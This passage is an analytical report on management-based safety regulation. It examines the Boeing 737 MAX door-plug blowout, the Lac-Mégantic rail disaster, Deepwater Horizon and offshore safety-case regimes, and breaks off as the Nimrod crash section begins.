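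Nobody wrote a removal record. The plug was open by the next morning, and Spirit's mechanics did their work. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September without replacing the bolts. The NTSB could not establish who opened or closed it. Boeing allowed only its 24-member door team to work on plugs, and none of them was on duty when the plug was closed. The team's one expert on plugs, who had about 25 years' experience, was on leave on both days. On the evening of the 19th, Boeing staff discussing how to refit the cabin exchanged a photograph of the closed plug. It shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty.

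On 20 September, a quality inspector signed off the job that included the rivet repair. She told investigators that she had checked that each step of the repair had a signature but had not looked at the aircraft. By then, wall panels covered the plug. Because there was no record of the plug's removal, the system contained no step for replacing the bolts, so the paperwork looked complete.

### A procedure that grew to more than 50 pages

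The workers who opened the plug broke a rule, but Boeing had made the rule hard to follow. The removal procedure ran to more than 50 pages, with links to other instructions, and listed more cases where staff did not need a record than cases where they did. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive told the NTSB that when staff failed to follow the procedure, the company added text to clarify it, which made it steadily more complex.

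Boeing and the FAA both knew about the problem. From 2018 to 2023, 16 regulatory compliance cases involved the procedure. Boeing disclosed nine of them and the FAA raised the other seven. Boeing also sent employees 12 alerts about it between 2020 and 2023, including a reminder about documentation in July 2023, eight weeks before someone opened the plug. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions each time, but the NTSB concluded that they had not worked.

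Boeing had also lost many of the experienced workers who could have managed without clear instructions as production fell after the MAX crashes and again during the pandemic. When Boeing expanded again in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. It did not assess the risk this created. New members of the door team learned by watching colleagues, and Boeing kept no list of the tasks they had to master. Apart from the expert on leave, none of the door team members whom the NTSB interviewed had ever opened a plug.

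Some evidence suggests that the failure was rare. A search of Boeing's records found 62 earlier occasions when staff had opened or removed a plug, each with a removal record. Airlines inspected nearly all of the 171 aircraft covered by the FAA's emergency order and found the bolts installed. The inspections are the stronger evidence, since a search of records is unlikely to find openings that nobody recorded.

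Boeing and Spirit have since designed a physical safeguard that protects passengers even if somebody again forgets to record the plug's removal. Cords will keep the bolts hanging in view after someone removes them, and workers will be unable to fit the wall panels until they have engaged additional catches.

### What the FAA's inspectors missed

The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at the Renton factory, including a comprehensive audit of the quality system, and recorded 68 alleged breaches. None of the 68 concerned the removal procedure, although inspectors told the NTSB that they knew of its history.

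The FAA's methods made it difficult to connect one case with another. Its audit software did not group repeated failures of the same procedure, and the agency normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case. Its risk-scoring tool was little help either. Boeing's output, range of models and use of suppliers were enough to put its main factories in the highest risk category every year. The score justified frequent audits, but the inspectors assigned to them did not know how it identified areas to examine. The FAA assigned five inspectors to the 737 programme, which was producing roughly 30 to 38 aircraft a month.

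Boeing also had a safety management system, separate from its quality system. No regulation yet required one, but Boeing had agreed to create it under a 2015 settlement with the FAA over alleged quality and certification lapses. The system began operating in June 2021. The FAA adviser who worked with Boeing on the system said the agency had accepted it because it established the necessary processes and procedures. When the NTSB interviewed 15 people from the production line after the accident, none could explain what a safety management system was. None of the FAA inspectors interviewed had audited the system, and most had not attended training on such systems.

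The NTSB called Boeing's system immature and found that it had not proactively identified the risk. This is a little harsh, because the system had identified the general hazard. Boeing opened a risk review of removals in June 2023, three months before the bolts went missing. But the review was still in progress when the plug blew out, and it did not lead Boeing to revise the procedure until June 2024.

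### Oversight since the accident

After the blowout, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production and audited the 737 line. The audit found compliance problems in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes, handled and stored parts, and controlled finished products. Boeing's approved quality system was already supposed to cover all three.

In February 2024, the expert panel that had examined Boeing's ODA unit reported a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, the attitudes and habits that determine how people treat risk at work. This finding applies only indirectly to the factory. The NTSB planned its own survey of Boeing's workforce, but after a seven-week strike it decided that the results would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It therefore reached no conclusion about the factory's safety culture or whether workers had been under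 undue pressure.

In April 2024, the FAA issued a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, as Congress had instructed in 2020. Boeing has until 2027 to comply. A system must have four parts: a safety policy set by senior management, a method for identifying and controlling hazards, checks on whether the controls work, and training and communication for staff. Boeing's voluntary system had the same four parts, but the FAA will now have a duty to oversee the system and will need inspectors who know how to do it.

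The FAA has meanwhile relaxed its restrictions, raising the limit on MAX production in stages from 38 a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). It approved the rate of 47 in May 2026 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Boeing's chief executive has since said that the company will need until some time in 2027 to prove it can sustain that rate (EconoTimes, 2026, *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027*). In November 2026, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

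Boeing has also regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval each aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA had taken over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) called limited delegation. The two sets of inspections produced comparable findings, and the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. It said its inspectors would keep monitoring production, including Boeing's safety management system, and would spend more time looking for problems earlier in the process.

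The comparison suggests that Boeing's staff were about as strict as the government's, but it cannot show whether either group would find a fault behind a wall panel. Boeing had delivered the Alaska aircraft three months before the blowout, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). At that time only the FAA was issuing certificates for the MAX, so the agency's final check must have passed an aircraft with four missing bolts. This supports the FAA's decision to move its inspectors to earlier stages of production.

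### The railway above Lac-Mégantic

Canada requires railways to have safety management systems under legislation passed in 1999. Each system must include safety goals, risk assessments, clear responsibilities, operating procedures and a way of monitoring whether they work. Michael Ferguson, then Canada's Auditor General, told the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities* (2013) that the railways have the primary responsibility for safe daily operation, while Transport Canada, the federal transport ministry, sets the rules and oversees compliance.

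The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway wrote its safety management system in 2002 but did not begin to implement it until 2010, according to a summary of the accident investigation in OHS Insider, a workplace-safety publication. Even then, it had no process for auditing its own safety and used its risk assessments inconsistently. It did not train, test or supervise its workers adequately, particularly in securing parked trains with hand brakes.

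The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigates accidents independently of the ministry, described the consequences in *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train on a slope about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic. The train carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. The engineer set the hand brakes on the locomotives and two other vehicles at the front, but on none of the tank cars. When he tested the hand brakes, he left the locomotives' air brakes on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train.

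The lead locomotive had been running badly and was giving off heavy smoke. The engineer and a traffic controller agreed to deal with it in the morning. It caught fire shortly before midnight, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. With no engine running, air leaked out of the brake system. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it reached 65 miles an hour before 63 tank cars derailed in the centre of town. The fires and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

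Transport Canada had inspected the mechanical condition of the cars that same day and found minor defects on two of them, which were corrected before departure. The inspection could not have revealed how the engineer would secure the train that night. To learn that, the ministry would have had to examine how MMA trained and supervised its engineers, which was the purpose of requiring a safety management system.

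### What Canada's auditors found

The safety board identified 18 factors in the accident. One was that Transport Canada had not audited MMA often or thoroughly enough to make sure it was managing its risks, according to The Canadian Press' *Lax safety, infrequent audits among 18 factors that led to Lac-Megantic disaster*. Wendy Tadros, who chaired the board, said Transport Canada knew about some of MMA's problems but had not always followed up on them. It had concentrated on making sure railways had a safety management system, according to AJOT's *Canada didn’t audit railway adequately before disaster*. MMA had one, but Tadros said it was not functioning.

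The problem extended well beyond MMA. In November 2013, four months after the derailment, Ferguson reported that over three years Transport Canada had completed only 26 percent of its planned audits of the 31 federal railways. Most of the completed audits examined only a few parts of a railway's system, so even the 26 percent overstates how much the ministry had checked (The Tyee, *Transport Canada completes 26 per cent of required safety audits*, 2013). Wanek-Libman noted in *Transport Canada to improve oversight plan following rail safety audit* that the ministry's oversight was insufficient to establish that railways had adequate and effective systems.

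A ministry can fix a low completion rate fairly easily by hiring auditors or planning fewer audits. Finding out whether the railways' systems work is harder. Ferguson's office had also recommended in 2013 that Transport Canada do this, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Independent Auditor’s Report*. The office's 2021 *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* found that the ministry was conducting more inspections and more audits of safety management systems, but had made little progress in assessing whether those systems were effective, despite 14 years of reports recommending that it do so. It also found that the ministry did not use its audit results to decide what to inspect.

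The minister, Omar Alghabra, replied in Transport Canada's *Minister Alghabra receives the Office of the Auditor General's 2021 report* (2021) that the department had acted on all of the 2013 recommendations. That can be consistent with the auditors' finding that it had not fully implemented them all. Transport Canada accepted six new recommendations and began building a database of its audit findings. The 2021 audit means that the department could not tell whether the railways' systems were effective more than two decades after Parliament had passed the legislation, though it does not prove that they were ineffective.

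### Checking that a system exists

Transport Canada confirmed that railways had management systems but seldom tested whether they worked. The FAA's failure was less simple, because its inspectors found dozens of departures from Boeing's quality procedures in a single year. However, they did not find out whether the repeated corrections to the removal procedure had changed what workers did. For Boeing's voluntary safety management system, the FAA did little more than accept that the company had established the right processes.

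Regulators check the documents first because an official can read a manual in an office and compare it with a list in the regulation. Testing the system requires time on site and some idea of what could go wrong there, but not always rare expertise. An inspector at Renton could have chosen a repair that required access behind a finished part and asked for the removal record. A railway inspector could have watched an engineer secure a train and noticed that the air brakes were still on during the test.

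Spot checks would probably have been more useful on the railway than in the factory, because MMA's weaknesses in training and supervision affected its ordinary operations. At Boeing, an inspector who sampled plug openings might have found dozens of proper records before finding the exception. The 16 compliance cases were a better warning because they showed that the procedure was failing for many kinds of part, but the FAA needed to look at the cases together to see this.

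### Capacity, and the case that only the execution failed

The National Academies committee warned that management-based rules depend on the capacity of both the firm and the regulator. MMA may never have had the means to run a good safety management system. Its track was poor, it had restricted speeds along the whole line, and it later became insolvent. Boeing had far greater means, but it had allowed experienced workers to leave faster than it trained replacements.

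Transport Canada's rail oversight programme had 149 full-time staff in 2021 for 75 railways, or about two per railway. More staff would help, but the FAA's 76 audits at one factory suggest that this would not be enough. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* recommends that regulators and industry collect data on precursors, the near misses and minor failures that may precede a disaster. Such data may be too loosely related to disasters to serve as a legal limit, but they can help a regulator judge whether its rules are having an effect. The FAA already had records of precursors at Boeing but lacked a good way to analyse them.

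Defenders of management-based regulation can argue that both accidents were failures of execution rather than design. If Boeing's workers had followed the removal procedure, they would have created a record, and an inspector would have had to check the bolts. MMA left its system unused for eight years. The investigators did not recommend abandoning the approach. The NTSB concluded that a fully developed safety management system would give Boeing a systematic way to identify and manage human risks in production. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB identifies systemic problems leading to Lac-Mégantic train accident* (2014) asked for more thorough audits and additional physical defences against runaway trains.

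The missing bolts also broke a product rule. The 737's approved design includes them, and Boeing was not allowed to deliver an aircraft that did not match it. That requirement was very specific, and nobody enforced it either. Replacing management-based rules with prescriptive ones would not have helped unless somebody had looked at the door plug before the panels went on.

The reply is less convincing for Canada. Even after 14 years of reports recommending the same remedy and a disaster that killed 47 people, Transport Canada had still not assessed whether railways' systems were effective. When competent people repeatedly fail at a task under that much pressure, the task is probably difficult, and a rule that depends on it is weak by design. Coglianese and Lazer had acknowledged this difficulty in 2003. For aircraft manufacturers, the NTSB's confidence in mandatory safety management systems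 is still untested, since Boeing does not have to comply with the new rule until 2027.

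## Deepwater Horizon and voluntary safety management offshore

Boeing and the MMA railway neglected management systems that the law required them to have. US law did not require offshore oil companies to have such systems on 20 April 2010, when oil and gas rose out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well released an estimated 5 million barrels of oil. BP had a safety management system, but no rule required the company to follow it.

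BP, as the well's operator, was responsible for the whole project. It hired Transocean, which owned the rig and employed nine of those who died, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement.

### What the law required in April 2010

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the Department of the Interior, regulated offshore drilling mainly through detailed rules about equipment and operations. The presidential commission on the disaster described these rules as "hundreds of pages of technical requirements", a phrase quoted in the National Academies' 2018 report. Operators also needed a permit for each well.

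Many of the rules began as standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), which has long had great technical expertise but is also the industry's main lobbyist. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), concluded that API's lobbying had compromised it as a source of safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach.

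MMS had a conflict of interest because it policed offshore safety while also leasing the seabed to oil companies and collecting the government's share of the proceeds. Offshore leasing became the second-largest source of revenue for the federal treasury, according to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Separate divisions of MMS handled the money and the safety rules, but both reported to the same director. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the National Commission, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety as a priority", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

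Politicians outside the agency also wanted more oil. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* links the break-up of MMS, a month after the spill began, to public and political attitudes about balancing production, revenue and the environment. MMS also lacked money for its safety work. Its funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium.

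### Proposals for a compulsory system, 1991 to 2009

MMS first proposed a safety management programme for offshore operators in 1991. Some companies asked the agency to wait for a voluntary standard, which API published in 1993 as Recommended Practice 75. Its subjects included hazard analysis, training, the condition of critical equipment, audits and management of change (reviewing the risks of a change before making it). The standard described what operators "should" do but did not require them to do it.

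The agency surveyed companies in 1995 and 1996, found that they were making progress, and put off deciding whether to make the programme compulsory. In 2006 it asked for views again and received eight comments. Four recommended requiring the full programme, three preferred to keep it voluntary but would accept a partial requirement, and one wanted it to remain entirely voluntary.

MMS finally proposed a compulsory system in June 2009, with four elements: hazard analysis, management of change, written operating procedures and mechanical integrity (keeping equipment fit for use). The evidence it published in the Federal Register (2009) included 33 investigations of major accidents from 2000 to 2007. MMS linked 19 of the accidents to poor hazard analysis, 18 to operating procedures, 15 to management of change and 12 to mechanical integrity, and many to more than one of these. It also reviewed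 1,443 incidents from 2001 to 2007 and linked most of them to human error or to operating and maintenance procedures.

These figures show that the four subjects often featured in accidents. The agency did not compare companies that had good systems with those that lacked them, so the figures cannot show how many accidents a compulsory system would have prevented.

The main opponents were API and the Offshore Operators Committee, whose members produced nearly all the oil and gas in the Gulf. In a joint letter, they said they found "no compelling reason" to make such programmes compulsory (Offshore Operators Committee and API, 2009). They argued that injury rates had fallen by more than 80 percent since 1996 and that compulsory programmes often became paperwork exercises. They noted that 14 of the 33 accidents involved a loss of well control, and said they could not see how the proposed system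 would have changed the outcome. They described well control as already "a vital and highly scrutinized activity".

Individual companies objected too. ExxonMobil complained that the proposal was stricter than API's own standard, and Enterprise Field Services said it would burden the agency's inspectors, according to letters excerpted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Offshore Drilling, Minerals Management Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) Rule*. Richard Morrison, BP's vice president for production in the Gulf, opposed what he called "extensive, prescriptive regulations". But Morrison (2009) proposed a shorter text that would have required every operator to follow Recommended Practice 75, including all four proposed elements. BP therefore objected more to the detail and paperwork than to a legal duty.

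A week after the blowout, API's *Straight Talk about Safety Rules* (2010) defended the industry's letter, saying the proposal was confusing and could force companies into a one-size-fits-all approach with no assurance of better safety.

The companies' opposition in 2009 came too late to explain why there was no compulsory system in April 2010. Comments closed on 15 September 2009, and operators would have had a year to comply after the final rule took effect, so BP would not have needed a system until September 2010 even if MMS had issued the rule the next day. The delays of the 1990s and early 2000s, which MMS agreed to, mattered more.

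### Four failures on the well

By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and was preparing the well for temporary abandonment, which meant sealing it so that BP could return later to produce oil. The table lists four things that went wrong and the part of the 2009 proposal that comes closest to each.

| What went wrong | Did a rule cover it? | What had MMS approved? | Nearest element of the 2009 proposal |
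|---|---|---|---|
| Halliburton pumped cement of a kind that had repeatedly failed its laboratory tests | No meaningful rule on cementing or on testing cement | The well's permit, but not the cement's test results | Hazard analysis |
| The crew and BP's supervisors misread a negative pressure test | No | A plan that included a test, but no standard for passing it | Operating procedures |
| BP repeatedly changed the abandonment procedure | Yes, the procedure needed approval | A version dated 16 April, which BP then changed | Management of change |
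| The blowout preventer did not seal the well | Yes, in detail | The permit, without proof that the device could cut the drill pipe | Mechanical integrity |

The cement at the bottom of the well was supposed to keep oil and gas out. The National Commission found that Halliburton's onshore managers let the cementing go ahead, apparently without first making sure that the mixture was stable. MMS had no rule requiring anyone to show it the test results.

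A negative pressure test checks whether the cement has worked. The crew reduces the pressure inside the well and watches for anything flowing in. If the seal is sound, the pressure should stay at zero after the crew releases it. At Macondo, the pressure in the drill pipe kept rising after the crew released it. The crew and BP's supervisors then checked a second pipe, saw no flow from it, and decided the well had passed. They began replacing the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. The commission called the negative pressure test a fundamental check on the well, yet federal rules did not require it or explain how to interpret it.

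BP rewrote its abandonment procedure several times in the final week. The version that MMS approved on 16 April allowed BP to set a cement plug more than 3,000 feet below the seabed, much deeper than the rules normally permitted. At that depth, BP had to remove more mud before setting the plug. After the approval, BP changed the order of the steps again. A management-of-change procedure would have required someone to consider how each revision changed the risk.

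The blowout preventer was a stack of valves on the seabed, with blades meant to cut the drill pipe and close the well in an emergency. Specific rules required operators to test the device regularly and submit information showing that its blades could cut the pipe they were using. The MMS engineer who approved BP's permit told investigators that he had not looked for this information and that nobody had told him to.

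The first two failures support the case against relying on technical rules, because MMS had not written rules for some of the most important decisions in deepwater drilling. By contrast, MMS had written a suitable rule for the blowout preventer but did not enforce it, so more technical requirements would not necessarily have helped.

### The system BP already had

BP told the Minerals Management Service in 2009 that its Operating Management System already included every element of the proposed rule. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had adopted some sound safety practices in their corporate policies but had not applied them at Macondo. BP's risk assessment for the well covered two fairly common problems, a stuck pipe and the loss of drilling fluid into the rock, but not a blowout.

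BP had also been measuring the wrong kind of safety. It reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, a period in which an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP's management had not distinguished occupational safety (slips, falls and similar accidents) from process safety (fires, explosions and leaks). The industry's 2009 letter relied on the same kind of injury statistics. An 80 percent fall in those injuries is an achievement, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a blowout.

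Transocean had commissioned a survey of its workforce, which covered the Deepwater Horizon in March 2010, weeks before the explosion. The reviewers considered the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". But 46 percent of the crew surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers also warned that crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not.

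The regulator had little information that could have warned it. When MMS proposed in 2003 to collect reports of more minor incidents, industry groups objected to the burden. The final rule of 2006 required reports of lost well control but not of every kick, an unwanted flow of fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout. MMS received no more than eight reports of lost well control a year from the Gulf. Transocean alone recorded 7 kicks in North America in 2006 and 19 in 2009. More drilling might explain some of that increase, but MMS could not check because it received reports of only the worst incidents.

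It is uncertain whether the 2009 proposal would have prevented the disaster. In it, MMS suggested that operators base their hazard analyses on two API guides written for production platforms, not for drilling. The industry also asked MMS to exclude mobile drilling rigs, such as the Deepwater Horizon, arguing that operators neither owned nor ran them. Even so, the proposal would have required BP to analyse and document changes in procedures, and MMS could have asked to see the documentation.

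### What the investigators recommended

The National Commission, the Chemical Safety Board and the National Academy of Engineering all found the regulation of offshore drilling inadequate. They recommended that operators have a stronger duty to analyse and control their own risks, with a more capable regulator to check them, rather than a return to technical rules alone.

The National Commission proposed an independent safety agency within the Interior Department and a version of the "safety case" used in the North Sea, where operators must present a structured argument that they have controlled an installation's major risks. In a 2011 report quoted by the Chemical Safety Board, the engineering academy recommended a hybrid system that would add a limited number of prescriptive rules to a "proactive, goal oriented risk management system".

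The commission also thought voluntary oversight could work if the industry organised it properly. Its model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Teams of about 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, inspect each nuclear site every two years. The institute's president tells the utilities' chief executives the inspection grades in a private meeting, where those with the worst plants have to explain themselves. In the 1980s the institute's inspectors reported that workers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on the job. The federal nuclear regulator ordered the plant to shut down, and several executives eventually lost their jobs.

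This success depends on outside pressure as well as goodwill. The industry's mutual insurer charges higher premiums for poorly rated plants and expects its members to belong to the institute. The regulator can also close a plant. Offshore operators faced nothing comparable if they neglected Recommended Practice 75. The nuclear institute is good evidence that companies can supervise one another, but only where they face consequences for ignoring their peers.

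### American and European fatality rates

From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died at a rate per hour worked that was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. The National Commission based this comparison on data from two industry associations and an international forum of regulators. It argued that the danger of the work could not explain the difference, because many of the same companies operated in both places. It attributed the gap to different safety cultures and regulatory systems.

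The fourfold difference is too large to dismiss lightly, and the comparison has some strengths. It adjusts for the amount of work and ends before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, so that disaster did not produce the gap. The industry also supplied much of the data.

But the two industries differ in other ways. Of the 132 firms operating production platforms in the Gulf in 2010, 117 worked only in shallow water, often on old platforms with few staff, whereas large international companies did most of the work in the North Sea. British and Norwegian offshore workers have a formal role in safety regulation, while American offshore workers do not belong to unions. The comparison cannot separate the effect of compulsory management systems from that of these differences.

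Countries also do not always define offshore deaths the same way, which can greatly affect comparisons. The National Academies, using different statistics from the commission's, reported an average of nearly four offshore deaths a year in the United States from 2009 to 2016, and about 0.7 in Britain from 2007 to 2015. The American figure includes helicopter crashes, which the British one leaves out. It also includes the Deepwater Horizon deaths, about a third of the American total. Neither figure adjusts for the number of workers.

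The death rate mainly reflects everyday dangers such as falls and lifting accidents. BP's history shows that a company can reduce these without controlling the risk of an explosion. Australia already used safety cases when a well at the Montara field off its coast blew out in August 2009, eight months before Macondo. The well's cement seal had failed, and the well leaked for more than two months. The fatality rates make it plausible that European regulation protected workers better, but they are weak evidence that it would have prevented a blowout.

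### The compulsory system and its audits

The Interior Department published its Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule in October 2010. The rule made all of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory, whereas the 2009 proposal had named four elements. Operators must analyse hazards, write operating procedures, manage changes, train workers, maintain equipment, investigate incidents and audit the programme.

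The government also broke up MMS. One new agency took over leasing, another, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), took over safety in 2011, and a separate office now collects the revenue. This removed the most direct conflict of interest, but it did not protect the regulator from politicians who wanted more drilling. The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that BSEE still answers to the Secretary of the Interior, who is also responsible for oil production, and that its director has the same rank as the MMS director had. In 2011 and 2012, members of Congress used hearings to press the new agency's leaders to approve drilling permits faster.

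Under the original rule, operators could use their own qualified staff to audit their programmes, but BSEE found that this did not ensure compliance. Operators showed more interest in documenting their programmes than in applying them, and tended to adopt standard programmes instead of designing their own. The industry had predicted much the same outcome in 2009.

The Department of the Interior's *Salazar, Bromwich Announce Proposed Rule to Further Strengthen Workplace Safety* (2011) set out changes that took effect in June 2013. The revised rule required operators to use outside auditors instead of their own and to involve employees in the programme. It also gave workers authority to stop dangerous work and made clear who had the final say over safety on each installation.

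The auditor sends BSEE a plan 30 days before each audit, and BSEE can change which facilities the audit covers. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor reports any deficiencies, and the operator must say how it will correct them and who is responsible. BSEE can then verify the corrections. BSEE relies on outside bodies to accredit the auditors, and by 2016 it had approved only one such body, the Center for Offshore Safety, which belongs to API. The National Commission had warned against putting the industry's safety organisation under API's control.

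In 2016 BSEE had about 120 inspectors and more than 2,000 facilities to visit. A typical inspection lasted a few hours, during which inspectors tested safety devices and worked through a list of possible violations. BSEE told the National Academies that judging a management programme was harder because it takes a strong understanding of offshore operations, which checklist inspections had not required of its staff.

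### What changed after 2010

The Chemical Safety Board called SEMS an improvement but considered it inadequate for preventing major accidents. An operator could comply by completing the required activities, whether or not they reduced the risk. The rule set no target for reducing risk, such as Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" standard, and left operators to decide which risks were unacceptable. The board also observed that API had not updated the underlying standard since 2004.

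Soon afterwards, in April 2016, BSEE issued its Well Control Rule, which dealt with several technical gaps exposed at Macondo. It set detailed requirements for blowout preventers and cementing, and called for real-time monitoring of some deepwater wells. Offshore regulations now require recognised engineering practices that reduce risk to the lowest practicable level, which partly answers the board's criticism.

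The industry and environmental groups then argued over the new technical rules. One of them required a margin of half a pound per gallon between the weight of the drilling mud and the weight at which it could fracture the rock. API (2018), with other trade associations, criticised this requirement as prescriptive. Earthjustice and other environmental groups objected that the government's planned revisions to the rule would remove important protections while it was trying to expand drilling. BSEE relaxed parts of the rule in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023. The National Academies still described the half-pound margin as a requirement that year.

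*Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023), a National Academies committee's review of the whole system, judged that the advantages of management-based regulation offshore outweighed its disadvantages because risks differ so much between sites. It also identified a weakness in the American version, in which BSEE does not review an operator's programme before work begins. A serious deficiency may therefore go unnoticed until the next three-yearly audit or a major failure. Small operators find the system burdensome, and contractors do at least 80 percent of the work.

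In the National Academies' *A Model for Assessing Industry Risk Profile* (2023), a committee divided the risk of an offshore catastrophe into 15 elements. It rated how well the industry managed each one, both in 2010 and at the time of the review, on a scale from "unacceptable" to "mature". The committee found that the industry and its regulators had made substantial improvements in managing the risk, although some were not yet mature. It could not estimate the risk numerically because companies still did too little to collect and share data on the minor failures that might precede a catastrophe. The ratings rest on the members' judgement, informed by the offshore management experience of three of them. The major trade associations declined to meet the committee.

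This expert opinion deserves some weight, but it cannot isolate the effect of SEMS. The Well Control Rule, new equipment for capping wells and BP's losses could all have contributed. BP put its total costs from the spill at $67 billion, which gave every other operator a strong reason to be careful whatever the regulations required.

### Two readings of the disaster

The Macondo blowout is strong evidence against relying on voluntary programmes for catastrophic risks, at least where nobody outside the company can penalise it for neglecting them. The industry wrote the voluntary standard, resisted making it compulsory and assured the government that its programmes were working. BP had a safety management system with all the right headings but still did not plan for a blowout.

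Deepwater Horizon is weaker evidence against management-based regulation, because no such regulation applied to the well. The binding rules were mostly technical and did not cover the cement tests or the negative pressure test, and the Minerals Management Service did not properly enforce the rule on the blowout preventer. The investigators concluded that the law should require companies to manage their risks. Congress's later pressure for faster permits suggests that relying on companies to do so voluntarily would not have become safer over time.

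Still, a legal duty might not have changed BP's behaviour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that BP had failed to maintain legally required control systems at its Grangemouth refinery in 2000. Three years later a corroded gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea, where safety cases were compulsory. The gas did not ignite, partly because the day was windy. BP admitted breaking the law and paid a fine of about $290,000, whereas in the Gulf it could ignore its own procedure for reviewing changes without breaking any rule.

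## Safety cases, paid auditors and compliance on paper

British law required a safety case for the North Sea platform where BP's gas line ruptured in 2003. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. American offshore operators have to show that they run a programme for managing risk, whereas British operators have to persuade a regulator that the risks on each platform are under control. The safety case approach depends on somebody reading the argument critically.

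Many regulators and customers rely on an outside auditor to check compliance, and the firm being audited usually chooses and pays that auditor. Both safety cases and audits can lead to paper compliance, where a firm meets a requirement in its documents without changing its practice.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that everyone on a platform could escape a fire. The author divides this into smaller claims and explains why they are enough together. For example, the smaller claims might be that the walls around the living quarters will hold back a fire for an hour and that the crew can reach the lifeboats in half an hour. The evidence might be a furnace test of the walls and the times from evacuation drills. The author also has to explain why the evidence applies, because a drill in daylight is a poor guide to an escape at night through smoke.

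Britain's nuclear inspectors look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). The regulator does not prescribe a format, but it expects the operator to identify hazards systematically, set the plant's safe operating limits, and justify the claim that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. An operator that departs from good practice must show that the cost of following it would be grossly disproportionate.

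In a safety case, the operator bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which proposes the method for advanced AI systems, says the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. A safety case must also reach a conclusion about the risk itself, which a purely management-based rule does not require. But because major accidents are rare, the regulator still has to rely largely on its own judgment of the firm's reasoning.

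### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Safety cases came from the nuclear industry, where Britain formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread to the offshore oil industry after leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the gas had most probably leaked from pipework attached to a pump under maintenance. The day shift had removed a safety valve and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift started the pump without knowing that the valve was missing. The operator, Occidental, had a permit system meant to prevent this, but its staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited the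 platform weeks earlier, but Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

Cullen recommended that operators present safety cases to the Health and Safety Executive, which would take over from the Department of Energy as the offshore regulator. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992 and barred any installation from operating unless the executive had accepted its case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes Cullen's view that a safety case is how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". Cullen wanted it to be part of a continuing dialogue, not a "one-off exercise" for the regulator's benefit.

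### How the Nimrod safety case was written

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died.

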